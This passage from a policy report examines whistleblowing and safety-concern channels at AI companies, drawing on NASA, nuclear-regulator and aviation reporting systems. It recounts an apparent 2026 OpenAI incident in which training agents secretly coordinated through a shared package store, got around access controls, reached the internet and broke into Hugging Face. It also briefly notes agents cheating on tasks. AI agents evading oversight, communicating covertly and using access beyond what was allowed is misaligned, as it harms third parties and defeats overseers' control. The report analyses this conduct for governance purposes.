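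The researchers had been raising safety concerns with the company about new model designs that could make a model's reasoning harder for humans to follow. Korbak had also argued internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, while a vice president wanted to protect the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says it did not fire the researchers for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

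If the researchers are right, the firings were retaliation, and also suppression to the extent that OpenAI wanted to limit their safety work with outsiders, though OpenAI's account would make them neither. A written explanation of the firings would at least give an investigator something to check. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

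Companies rarely describe a dismissal as punishment for safety work. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google dismissed several employees who had raised ethical or scientific objections, and often presented the cases as security or academic disputes. Some of those descriptions may have been accurate, but an investigator who accepts a company's stated reason without checking it will miss any suppression it conceals.

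The effect on colleagues may matter more than the original dispute. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons, staff who believe otherwise may not warn the company about problems.

### Definitions from government science

US federal agencies have long had to deal with interference in research, so their policies are a good source of wording. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) includes a model policy for agencies. The model policy's main prohibition, as quoted by the public-health blog The Pump Handle, covers "political interference or inappropriate influence" at every stage of research, from funding and design to review and reporting. The framework dates from the Biden administration,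 and agencies may no longer apply it, but a company can still borrow the wording.

The list of stages is the useful part because it shows staff that interference can happen while someone is designing or reviewing a test, long before anyone argues about publication. The model language from the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit, is more concrete about conduct and names censorship and pressure on scientists to alter their work.

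A company could not adopt the federal prohibition unchanged. Political influence over an agency's research grants is suspect because the agency is supposed to serve the public, but commercial influence over a company's research budget is ordinary management. A company would therefore have to leave out funding, or include only cuts made in response to a finding. It would also have to define "inappropriate", since the word alone doesn't establish what pressure is reportable. The policy could prohibit anyone from pressing staff to omit, alter, conceal or destroy a safety test, finding or warning so that decision-makers do not get an accurate account of it.

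Staff may not know that interference is reportable if no policy defines it. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reviewed agencies within the US health department. It found that they had no procedures that defined political interference in scientific decisions or described how to report it.

A definition of reportable pressure on safety work should cover the people most likely to interfere. AIP's *OSTP Advancing New Scientific Integrity Principles* recounts a dispute at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, over an official statement about Hurricane Dorian. A review found that an official had violated the scientific-integrity policy. He disputed the finding, partly because he said the policy did not apply to the statement. NOAA took no punitive action, but recommended that its parent department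 adopt a policy covering political leaders as well as career staff.

A federal task force concluded that many agencies were poorly prepared for interference by senior leaders, or by people who use or communicate science but don't do it themselves. Both groups could interfere with safety work at an AI company, where an executive sets the launch date and lawyers or communications staff may edit the safety report. A policy should name both groups, and a concern about an executive should go to someone who does not work for that executive.

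### Lost arguments and accusations

Critics can fairly object that if "pressure" is reportable, any researcher who loses an argument about priorities can accuse the winner of suppression. The objection is a serious one for the wording in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which includes pressure to compromise safety standards, because a researcher could make that claim about almost any launch date she disagrees with.

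The policy should require anyone reporting pressure on safety work to name an act, such as deleting a result, changing a conclusion or threatening a colleague. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is a useful test of this rule. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen safety reports for twelve launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his view that the company sprints from launch to launch without taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

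Robinson's criticism, as reported there, is about priorities and culture. He did not allege that anyone had altered his reports or silenced him, so he would have no complaint of suppression, but he would have a serious safety concern and be unusually well placed to judge it. A policy that accepted such concerns would let him raise his without accusing a particular manager of misconduct. If a policy covered suppression but not honest safety concerns, staff would have a reason to present every concern as suppression. The objection therefore applies more to such a policy than to one that covers both.

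Requiring an act also makes the first stage of an investigation quicker and fairer to managers. The investigator can start by checking the file to see whether the researcher's finding reached the decision-maker in a form the researcher would recognise, which doesn't require an opinion about how dangerous the model is. If the finding arrived intact and nobody threatened the researcher, there is usually little left to investigate as misconduct, and the technical disagreement can go to people who understand it.

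This approach will miss quieter pressure. A manager may never ask for a change, but staff may notice that colleagues with reassuring results get promoted. Sattizahn described a Facebook team whose members feared for their jobs if they did not quickly build something that raised engagement. A team in that position can neglect safety without being told to. A rule against this kind of pressure would be hard to write without also covering ordinary ambition, so the company would have to look for it in patterns of promotions and departures.

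### Misleading statements to outsiders

Misleading statements belong in a separate category mainly because a company can mislead outsiders without putting any pressure on its researchers. It might let evaluators work freely and give the board their full results, then publish a flattering summary. The evaluators would have no complaint about how their managers treated their work, but regulators and customers would be relying on misleading information. A lawyer or press officer who had seen both the results and the summary might be the first to notice. A second reason for the separate category is that the law treats misleading statements differently, since SB 53 already forbids some of them.

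Breaches of an agreed process and false statements about them often occur together. According to a letter to Altman from the lawmakers Warren and Trahan, a version of Microsoft's Bing that included the unreleased GPT-4 was tested in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it. The test looks like a breach of an agreed process, and the denial was a separate false statement. An employee might easily have known about one and not the other.

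Suppressing evidence can also make a misleading statement literally true. Sattizahn alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that the company could claim not to know about them. A company that does this can tell a regulator that it has no evidence of a problem. A whistleblowing policy should therefore cover not only false statements but also statements that are accurate only because the company avoided or destroyed the evidence.

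Redactions raise a milder version of the problem. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Companies have good reasons to keep model designs secret. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers know something is missing and can trust the report a little less. If a company insisted that an evaluator hide its redactions, that would be a reportable concern, even if every published sentence were true.

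The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI also raised the question of what the company had told outsiders. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. Representative Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. Constantin reports that after the New York Times revealed the two employees' emails, the lawmakers sent a second letter complaining that OpenAI's reply had not mentioned those warnings.

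Whether the omission was misleading depends largely on what the lawmakers had asked. It also matters who at OpenAI knew about the emails. If the people who drafted the reply knew and left them out to make the company look better, an employee could report the reply as a misleading statement to Congress. If they didn't know because an executive had kept the emails from them, suppression would be the better description. An employee who had seen both the emails and the reply probably wouldn't know which had happened, so a policy should let her report the discrepancy without choosing between the two.

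## How do other high-risk industries handle concerns when no rule is broken?

Three American systems let engineers and regulators formally raise safety concerns without alleging that anyone broke a rule: NASA's dissent procedure, the nuclear regulator's process for differing professional opinions, and a confidential reporting system for aviation.

### NASA's dissent procedure after Columbia

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who studied the film could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they asked for images of the shuttle in orbit. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests, but NASA never obtained the images. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts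 died.

The engineers wanted images of the wing to find out how serious the damage was. They had not accused anyone of misconduct. Managers asked whether the images were a mandatory requirement, but the engineers could hardly show that they were without first seeing them.

The shuttle's original specification did not allow the tank to shed foam, so an engineer could have pointed to a broken rule. But the tank had shed foam on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. If the engineer had been required to report a violation, her report would have started an inquiry into the tank's history, but she needed a picture of the wing within days.

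NASA (2013) traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report. The agency renamed the procedure Formal Dissent in 2020. According to NASA (2023), it covers a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that the dissenter thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says staff should interpret those interests broadly, to include safety and mission or project success.

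At NASA, an engineer who disagrees with a decision normally starts by raising it informally. If discussion does not settle the matter, she can document her reasons and make the dissent formal. Senior specialists in engineering, safety or health, called Technical Authorities, then guide it through the process. The dissent can go up one level of management at a time, if necessary to the head of the agency, and someone more senior than the engineer decides it. NASA promises that nobody will punish or suppress her for dissenting.

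NASA's dissent procedure excludes mere preferences. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of NASA training slides, gives examples such as "The other alternative is better" and a choice that the engineer "can live with". A dissent needs a sound rationale, and the dissenter must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. These conditions filter out a lot of ordinary disagreement without requiring a broken rule or a minimum number of potential deaths. The engineers who wanted images of Columbia's wing would easily have met the conditions.

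In a 2005 provision of the U.S. Code, Congress required NASA to develop a plan to protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health and safety, or "substantial and specific factors that could threaten the success of a mission". Protecting reports about mission success goes beyond the danger tests in most American whistleblower laws.

NASA says in its training slides that dissents have led to safety improvements in many cases. This is the agency's own claim, and it gives little indication of how often dissenters are right or how they fare afterwards. A formal procedure also helps only if people use it. During Columbia's flight, the engineer Rodney Rocha wrote a strongly worded email about the missing images but never sent it to the managers. *Dissenting Opinions*, from NASA's safety office, advises managers to seek out dissent actively, because decision-makers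 never heard some technically sound views before past accidents.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Its own staff can challenge a settled agency position by filing a differing professional opinion. NRC (2023) allows these on a broad range of technical, legal and policy issues, as long as they relate to the agency's mission. The process works as follows:

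1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with the relevant managers, unless special circumstances prevent this.
2. She submits a form that summarises the agency's position, explains how her view differs and why it matters for safety, and proposes alternatives. She may also suggest members for a review panel.
3. The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement decide whether the concern belongs in the process. They may first try to settle it quickly in a meeting.
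4. A panel, normally of three people, agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and reviews them. One member should come from her list, if she provided one. The chair normally comes from outside the responsible office, and members should, as far as possible, have played no direct part in forming the disputed position.
5. The head of the responsible office considers the panel's report, which is not binding, and sends the employee a written decision with reasons.
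6. If she is still dissatisfied, she may appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Differing Professional Opinion program excludes misconduct and personnel grievances; allegations of fraud, waste or reprisal go to the agency's inspector general, and grievances go through other procedures. The program also excludes anonymous submissions, and repeat submissions without significant new information. Staff who object to a draft use a separate "non-concurrence" process, because the agency has not yet settled its position.

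The NRC asks employees not to name individuals on the form, and tells the panel to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. The panel can therefore say that the agency is wrong without finding any colleague at fault, which largely answers the worry about fairness to managers. In return, the employee must carry out the final decision even if she still disagrees.

The NRC also has people outside the dispute examine whether the employee is right. OpenAI does not promise this in its review of AI Safety Concerns, so the NRC's process offers more to an employee who thinks the decision-makers are wrong.

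### How often NRC staff dissent, and whether they trust the process

NRC staff rarely use the process. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which one was withdrawn and 24 had led to decisions. In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency's executive director, Mike King, said staff now file about ten cases a year or fewer, including objections to drafts. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, so these numbers give little reason to fear that staff would contest everything. The low numbers could mean that informal discussion usually resolves disagreements, or that people are afraid to file.

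The evidence on trust is mixed. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed an opinion and still worked there. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey excluded people who had left the agency after filing, and they may have had worse experiences.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes much less favourable results from a survey of staff who had filed formal objections, apparently through the process for drafts. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

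NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisals. In 2015, about 62% of all staff were willing to use the two processes and about 15% were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82% said they feared negative consequences. The inspector general had found several people whose ratings fell right after they objected to a draft, but could not show that the objection was the cause.

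Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, read the same study much more harshly. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. A source gave him an uncensored page about a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions. It showed that everyone who answered reported a negative consequence, though he conceded that this might be only one person. His better argument is that the NRC's own surveys found a perception among its staff that raising concerns will lead to reprisal, which is how the NRC defines a chilling effect.

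Trust also depends on rank. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), which 2,132 employees completed, found that senior and middle managers rated the processes for differing views well above the agency average, while staff who supervise nobody rated them significantly below it. The people most likely to need the processes therefore trusted them less than the managers who run them did. An AI company that asks only its leaders whether staff feel free to speak up could overestimate how free staff feel.

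The NRC has also struggled to resolve differing opinions quickly. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days, or more than six months, for each one, and the agency has not always met it. Congress told the NRC to keep each dispute's effect on its schedules in proportion to the dispute's safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, likewise wanted the agency to hear differing views without spending disproportionate effort on them.

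In March 2026 the NRC announced a new goal of 11 to 21 business days. Staff who review a case now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each concern by its safety significance. King said the faster process would be just as thorough, but the agency had tested it on only two objections to drafts, which took an average of 7.5 business days, so it is too early to tell whether that is true. The screening tool also makes the first judgement about a concern much more important, because if the screeners underestimate a danger, fewer people will look at it closely enough to correct them.

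### The safety-conscious work environment at nuclear plants

The NRC expects the plants it regulates to maintain what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff "feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation". These concerns don't have to involve violations. According to the NRC's reprisal study, a concern can be protected even if it proves wrong, as long as it is reasonably connected to a harm the employee fears and is not "total speculation".

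Plant workers can also take an allegation directly to the NRC. The NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* defines an allegation as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities the agency regulates. "Inadequacy" seems to cover a worker's concern that a maintenance procedure is too weak, even if everyone follows it correctly. Concerns about a chilling effect were the third most common kind of issue in 2024, though they fell 40% from 2023. The NRC can therefore tell a plant that its staff are afraid to speak up, a check that no frontier AI company has in the same form.

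### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

NASA also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976 and collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to act as a third party because people might not trust a system run by the body that punishes them.

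Reports to NASA's programme may describe "both unsafe occurrences and hazardous situations", according to programme text quoted by Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. A pilot can report a confusing runway sign that nearly caused a collision or that she thinks could cause one. She can also report her own mistake. NASA accepts reports whether or not anyone broke a rule, but a broken rule does affect what the reporter needs in return.

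NASA's analysts review each report and remove names and other identifying details. If they see a hazard, they can alert someone who can fix it. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still find that the pilot broke the rule but will waive the penalty under certain conditions. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime or an accident. The pilot must also have filed her report within 10 days and have had no violation in the previous five years (NASA, 2017).

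The system excludes accidents and crimes. The FAA's *Business Rules* says that accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Department of Justice. These exclusions keep the system focused on warnings and prevent people from using a safety report to escape prosecution. The Board already investigates accidents fully, so a confidential report is most useful before one happens.

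An AI company could not copy the exclusion for crimes unchanged. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would be a crime if a person did it. An employee who noticed a milder version of that behaviour in a test should be able to report it as a hazard, because the exclusion is meant to deny protection to human offenders.

By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports, recently about 7,900 a month, and had issued more than 6,350 alerts, or roughly one for every 230 reports. The other reports may still be useful for research or spotting patterns, but fewer than 20% enter the public database. An older article by InvestigateWest said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, although the programme's funding had not grown since 1997. Reading a large number of reports evidently takes far fewer resources than following up each one.

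The volume of reports suggests that people in aviation trust NASA to keep their names confidential. It is weaker evidence that they report out of concern for safety, because a pilot who fears a penalty has a selfish reason to file. The motive may not matter much, since a report filed to avoid a penalty can be as informative as one filed out of concern for safety.

### What company hotlines show

Private-sector companies have hotlines, but usually no equivalent of a review panel or a NASA analyst. The best-known study of these hotlines is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). It used more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand American listed companies, supplied by NAVEX, which sells hotline systems. The study compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the company's later fines and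 lawsuits.

Companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements over the following years. This suggests that a busy hotline doesn't mean a company is badly run. One explanation is that managers learn of problems early enough to fix them.

But the study cannot show that reporting caused the improvement. A company with honest managers may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Comparing companies of similar size and type does not rule this out, because culture was not randomly assigned. The sample also includes only one vendor's clients. The outcomes are fines and lawsuits, which mostly follow breaches of law, so the study offers only indirect support for accepting concerns that involve no breach.

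NAVEX also publishes an annual benchmark. In its 2025 report, the median company received about 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2024 and substantiated a little under half of the reports it investigated. NAVEX sells the systems that receive the reports, so it has an interest in convincing companies that a high volume is healthy. Its clients may also take reporting more seriously than other companies do.

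At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 reports a year. Most would probably be about ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or conflicts of interest, because those make up most hotline reports elsewhere. The benchmark can't be used to predict how many would be about dangerous models.

The substantiation rate is even less useful for safety concerns, because investigators often can't confirm or refute warnings about a future danger. The NRC's process suits these warnings better because it ends with a reasoned decision about what the agency should do.

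### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

AI companies could copy much of the procedure. Even without a mature science of AI safety, a company can appoint reviewers from outside the team concerned, agree with the employee on what the issue is, and explain its decision in writing. It can also let the employee take a disagreement above her manager, even if no regulator oversees the company.

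Reviewers at an AI company would have less agreed evidence to rely on than reviewers in other industries. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a section of shuttle wing, and it made a large hole. Engineers agreed on what the test meant, even though many had doubted that foam could do so much damage. Researchers can test whether today's model evades its monitors, but they disagree about how well such a test predicts the behaviour of a more capable model. A panel at an AI company would therefore end in disagreement more often than in a clear answer. Its review could still be useful, because leaders would at least learn that informed people disagree and what further test might help.

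Independent reviewers may also be scarce. The NRC can draw on staff from other offices and, for very specialised questions, on national laboratories. At an AI company, the few people who understand a new model well enough to review a concern may be the ones who built it. Outside experts could help, but the company would have to show them confidential material, and sharing such material had already caused conflict at OpenAI before it dismissed the three researchers.

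The lack of an outside regulator weakens the comparison with ASRS more than the others. The FAA can offer pilots relief from a penalty, and NASA can receive their reports without being their employer or regulator. An AI company can promise not to discipline staff who report their own mistakes, but it can't waive a state's penalties or receive reports as an independent body. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't run a confidential system for reporting near misses across the industry.

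AI companies also have a much shorter incident record. An aviation analyst can check a report of a confusing instruction against decades of similar reports to see whether it is part of a pattern. When an employee first reports an unfamiliar behaviour in a model, reviewers have little to compare it with and may dismiss it as an oddity. The lack of a record is also a reason to collect these early reports. NASA had no archive when ASRS opened in 1976, and it built one by accepting reports whose importance nobody could yet assess.

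Frontier companies would also have to work faster than the NRC used to. A review that took 135 business days could easily end after the launch it concerned. GPT-4o, for example, had a week of testing before its launch. Even the NRC's new goal of 11 to 21 business days might be too slow for an employee who objects shortly before a release. The Columbia engineers had 16 days between launch and re-entry, so a longer review would not have helped them.

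## Should loss-of-control concerns be reportable when no rule is broken?

Staff at the nuclear regulator file about ten objections a year or fewer, so accepting concerns without a violation need not overwhelm an organisation. But engineers have studied nuclear plants for decades, and a worry that an AI system might escape control is usually much harder to check. A company could fairly doubt that such a worry belongs in a whistleblowing channel. The breakout at OpenAI in July 2026 is the most useful test so far, because some staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier.

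### What OpenAI staff saw before the breakout

In the technical report it published that August, OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour back to May. Some training tasks were impossible as set, because they depended on files that the agents could not reach. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a missing file in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the store into an improvised message board. The behaviour then became more serious:

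| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes | Apparently nothing |
| About 26 May | Used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory and scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
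| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the compromise, took the system offline and fixed the flaws they knew of |
| 8–13 July | Found a new way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody linked the attack to OpenAI's agents until 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

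According to the entry for late June, the responders worked out that agents in a cybersecurity test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. For more than a week, some people in the company had information that those leaders needed.

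OpenAI's public account also changed. According to Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, the company described the message boards as undetected when two of its staff spoke about the incident at a security conference in early August. Later that month, it wrote that an internal team had seen some of the activity in May. The two accounts may be compatible, since nobody seems to have noticed the first notes. But one would also expect them to differ this way if few people in the company heard what the team had seen.

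There is little independent evidence on this point. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the July attack. But OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June, and their agreement with the company excluded the earlier training incidents and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Outsiders depend on OpenAI and on the employees who spoke to the New York Times to learn what staff knew beforehand.

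Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI says all current frontier models sometimes cheat on tasks, and most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. In one training run it later reviewed, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, while the more serious cases rose sharply. Someone who saw a single note in May could easily have taken it for another example of a familiar, minor problem.

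### Did any rule cover the signs?

The agents got around many restrictions, but these were restrictions on software. A whistleblowing policy that covers only violations requires the reporter to say what a person or the company did wrong, which would have been difficult in May.

OpenAI's policy lists bypassing access controls and creating unauthorised communication channels as examples of Misconduct. If an engineer had built a secret message board and used it to get past a firewall, her colleagues could have reported her. When AI agents did the same, nobody in particular had misbehaved. (OpenAI's definition of its personnel does include "agents", but it presumably means human ones.)

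To argue that a rule had been broken, an employee could have cited the Preparedness Framework, which calls for monitoring in some settings, but it is doubtful that this applied to a closed test. In May, agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, so someone who knew this could have alleged unauthorised access to another company's service. But OpenAI had not intended this access, and its account doesn't indicate that staff knew about it at the time.

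OpenAI's incident procedures were not much help either. The company writes that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety or security incident. It is only now listing the behaviours that staff must escalate and deciding who may halt a test. The on-call staff in June therefore seem to have had no defined criteria for stopping the test. Their advice to let it continue was a mistake, but it probably broke no rule.

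A policy limited to violations would have given these employees little basis for a report, but OpenAI's policy was wider. Since January 2026 it had covered concerns about new model capabilities and weak monitoring, yet OpenAI mentions no report through that channel in its account of the months before the breakout. The incident is therefore poor evidence that a wide scope prevents accidents. The two employees who warned executives about monitoring also got an answer about the release schedule, which suggests that a company can accept a concern and still not act on it.

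Better monitoring might have warned OpenAI of the breach earlier, but it probably wouldn't have removed the need for whistleblowers. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. A day's warning is also much less than the six weeks between the internal team's observation and the attack. OpenAI doesn't seem to think monitoring can fully replace staff, since its new escalation protocol covers both automated alerts and misaligned behaviour that employees notice.

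### Rules written before the danger

A new model's most dangerous behaviour may be something nobody imagined when the rules were written. The staff who train and test the model are likely to see it first. As Transformer points out, a dangerous capability can emerge while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders have access to it. A policy that covers only rule violations will exclude these observations when the company knows least about the danger and most needs to hear about it.

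The Institute for Law & AI makes a related case for whistleblower laws, which it regards as a cheap way for the government to gather information. On this view, an employee's report is valuable if it tells the authorities something they don't know, whether or not it describes a violation. The same reasoning applies inside a company, where the board and senior leaders depend on what researchers tell them.

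Insiders are not always the first to see problems. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site's defences as early as 13 May. One outside expert called this a "clear warning sign", although the researchers had no evidence that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI had previously disclosed some of the activity, but apparently not all.

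Insiders can also miss what is in their own records. Agents in the July attack wrote openly in their reasoning about finding the message board, but many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Wijk and colleagues needed AI tools and about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse roughly 1,300 of them. An open channel will therefore collect only concerns about what somebody happened to look at. Still, OpenAI's staff had a chance to notice in May, whereas Wiedermann-Moeller made his discovery after the attack gave him a reason to search.

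A company could cover more of these concerns by writing broader rules instead of adding a separate category. If a framework required "adequate monitoring of every model", an employee who thought the monitoring inadequate could allege a violation. But the recipient would still have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate, and the employee would have to accuse a colleague of breaking a rule to raise the question. An honest disagreement would then look like an allegation of misconduct, which a narrow scope is supposed to prevent.

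Another argument for a wide scope is that employees often can't tell whether a rule applies. Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, so an evaluator working alone can hardly be expected to know. Estimating harm is no easier. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a commentary on the draft of California's law, notes that something that later proves catastrophic may at first just "look odd".

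This argument supports less than it seems to, because a policy can cover *suspected* violations and protect reporters who are honestly wrong, as most policies do. Anthropic also lets staff ask informally whether something might breach its Responsible Scaling Policy. These measures would be enough for the evaluator who suspects that a clause applies, but they would not help a member of the team that saw the message board in May, who may have had no clause in mind. The case for accepting concerns without a violation therefore rests mainly on dangers that the rules have missed, and less on confusion about what the rules mean.

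### What people do without an internal route

Employees who find no internal route for a serious worry may take it to the press or keep it to themselves. Transformer suggests that good internal channels could act as a "pressure valve", letting a company deal with problems early and making staff less likely to take their documents elsewhere. Its reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, adds that they usually approach journalists as a last resort, almost all of them after trying an official channel and failing.

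That observation comes from a biased sample, because a journalist rarely meets people whose companies dealt with the problem. It is weak evidence of how often internal channels work. But it does suggest that people go outside because nobody responded to them, and not simply because their company lacked a formal way to report concerns. The two OpenAI employees, for example, spoke to the Times after their emails to executives had apparently changed nothing. OpenAI's policy covered their concern throughout, but its wide scope did not keep the matter inside the company.

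Widening the list of reportable subjects would therefore do little to reduce leaks unless the company also answered the reports. A narrow list could still make leaks more likely, because someone who learns that her concern is out of scope already knows that the company will not address it.

Insiders can also consult outsiders without leaking confidential information. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts. An employee who is unsure whether an odd result matters might reasonably start there, especially if she expects her manager to be dismissive, but the company would usually be better off hearing the question first.

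The Institute for Law & AI expects that many people who could come forward will not do so by default, and that reducing their uncertainty would persuade some of them. It offers no measurements, and silence is harder to study than leaks because it leaves no record. Still, a researcher who already doubts her own judgement seems likely to say nothing if the policy appears to require an accusation.

### Disagreement and vague reports

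The main objection to making these concerns reportable is that they may reflect disagreement rather than wrongdoing. Researchers who have read the same test results may reach different conclusions about whether a model is safe, and somebody has to decide. If everyone who disagrees with the decision can take it to a compliance team, that team may end up reviewing safety decisions with less expertise than the people who made them.

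OpenAI's policy contains a fairly good answer, although OpenAI does not present it as one. The company's reviewers try to establish whether the right people had enough information, which they can often do without deciding who is right about the model.

Such a review could have helped in early July 2026. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. A member of the June response team would have needed to show only that those leaders lacked a relevant fact, not prove that another breakout was coming.

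This answer works less well when everyone has the facts and still disagrees. Suppose OpenAI's leaders had read a full account of the message board, discussed it and restarted the tests anyway. The reviewers could then have closed the case as a business decision, and the employee's only complaint would have been that the leaders were wrong. A company may reasonably decline to reopen that argument every time. It should still record the objection, because new evidence could later make it look much stronger.

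Some reports are too vague even for this kind of review. A reviewer can check almost nothing in a report like "The new model seems evasive." OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report of Misconduct that is too vague. Reports about loss of control will probably have this problem more often, because the employee may be describing an impression from hundreds of conversations or a pattern she cannot reproduce on demand.

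However, a company can often do something useful before it knows whether such a report is correct, such as asking for examples, saving the relevant logs or running another test. After Artifactory failed, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads within about a day. It could have considered a similar precaution in May without first deciding whether the notes were the start of an attack. Reviewers should probably set aside reports that suggest no example, test or precaution, but they would find it difficult to recognise those reports from the subject alone.

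### Open debate and internal rivalry

A formal channel might also make ordinary debate worse. A researcher can now tell a colleague over lunch that a model worries her, and the colleague can reply that she is overreacting. If either of them thinks the remark could lead to a formal report, they may both speak more carefully. Managers could also start to assume that nobody objects if nobody has filed a report, and staff could save their objections for the formal channel.

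OpenAI takes this risk seriously and says that safety concerns are often best raised in research, product and launch discussions, because evaluating them is a "high context endeavor". That is a good reason to encourage people to talk to the team first, as NASA's dissent procedure does, but not to prevent them from raising the concern elsewhere. The June responders handled the alert through normal channels, but their most important finding did not reach the relevant leaders in a form they understood.

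Rivalry could also distort reporting. Teams at a frontier company presumably compete for computing power and launch dates, so a researcher could report a competing team's model as dangerous in the hope of delaying it. A rule against bad faith would address only part of this problem, because people easily believe that a project they dislike is flawed, so a rival's report can be sincere.

A self-interested warning can still be correct, and a rival may be the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to find the flaw. Rivalry would become dangerous if any report automatically stopped a launch. If reviewers first look at the evidence and only they or senior leaders can impose a delay, a rival gains little from a weak report. In urgent cases, though, a company may need to pause a test before looking at the evidence in detail. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot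 establish within 30 minutes that a severe automated alert is false. Applying the same rule to every employee's report would make it much easier to abuse.

### Fairness to the people named

An employee accused of breaking a rule can show that she ran the test or that the rule didn't apply to her. If a colleague instead calls her judgement dangerous, she may have nothing so specific to disprove, and the suspicion can linger even if nothing goes wrong. If the report is anonymous, she also can't point out that the reporter misunderstood a meeting they both attended.

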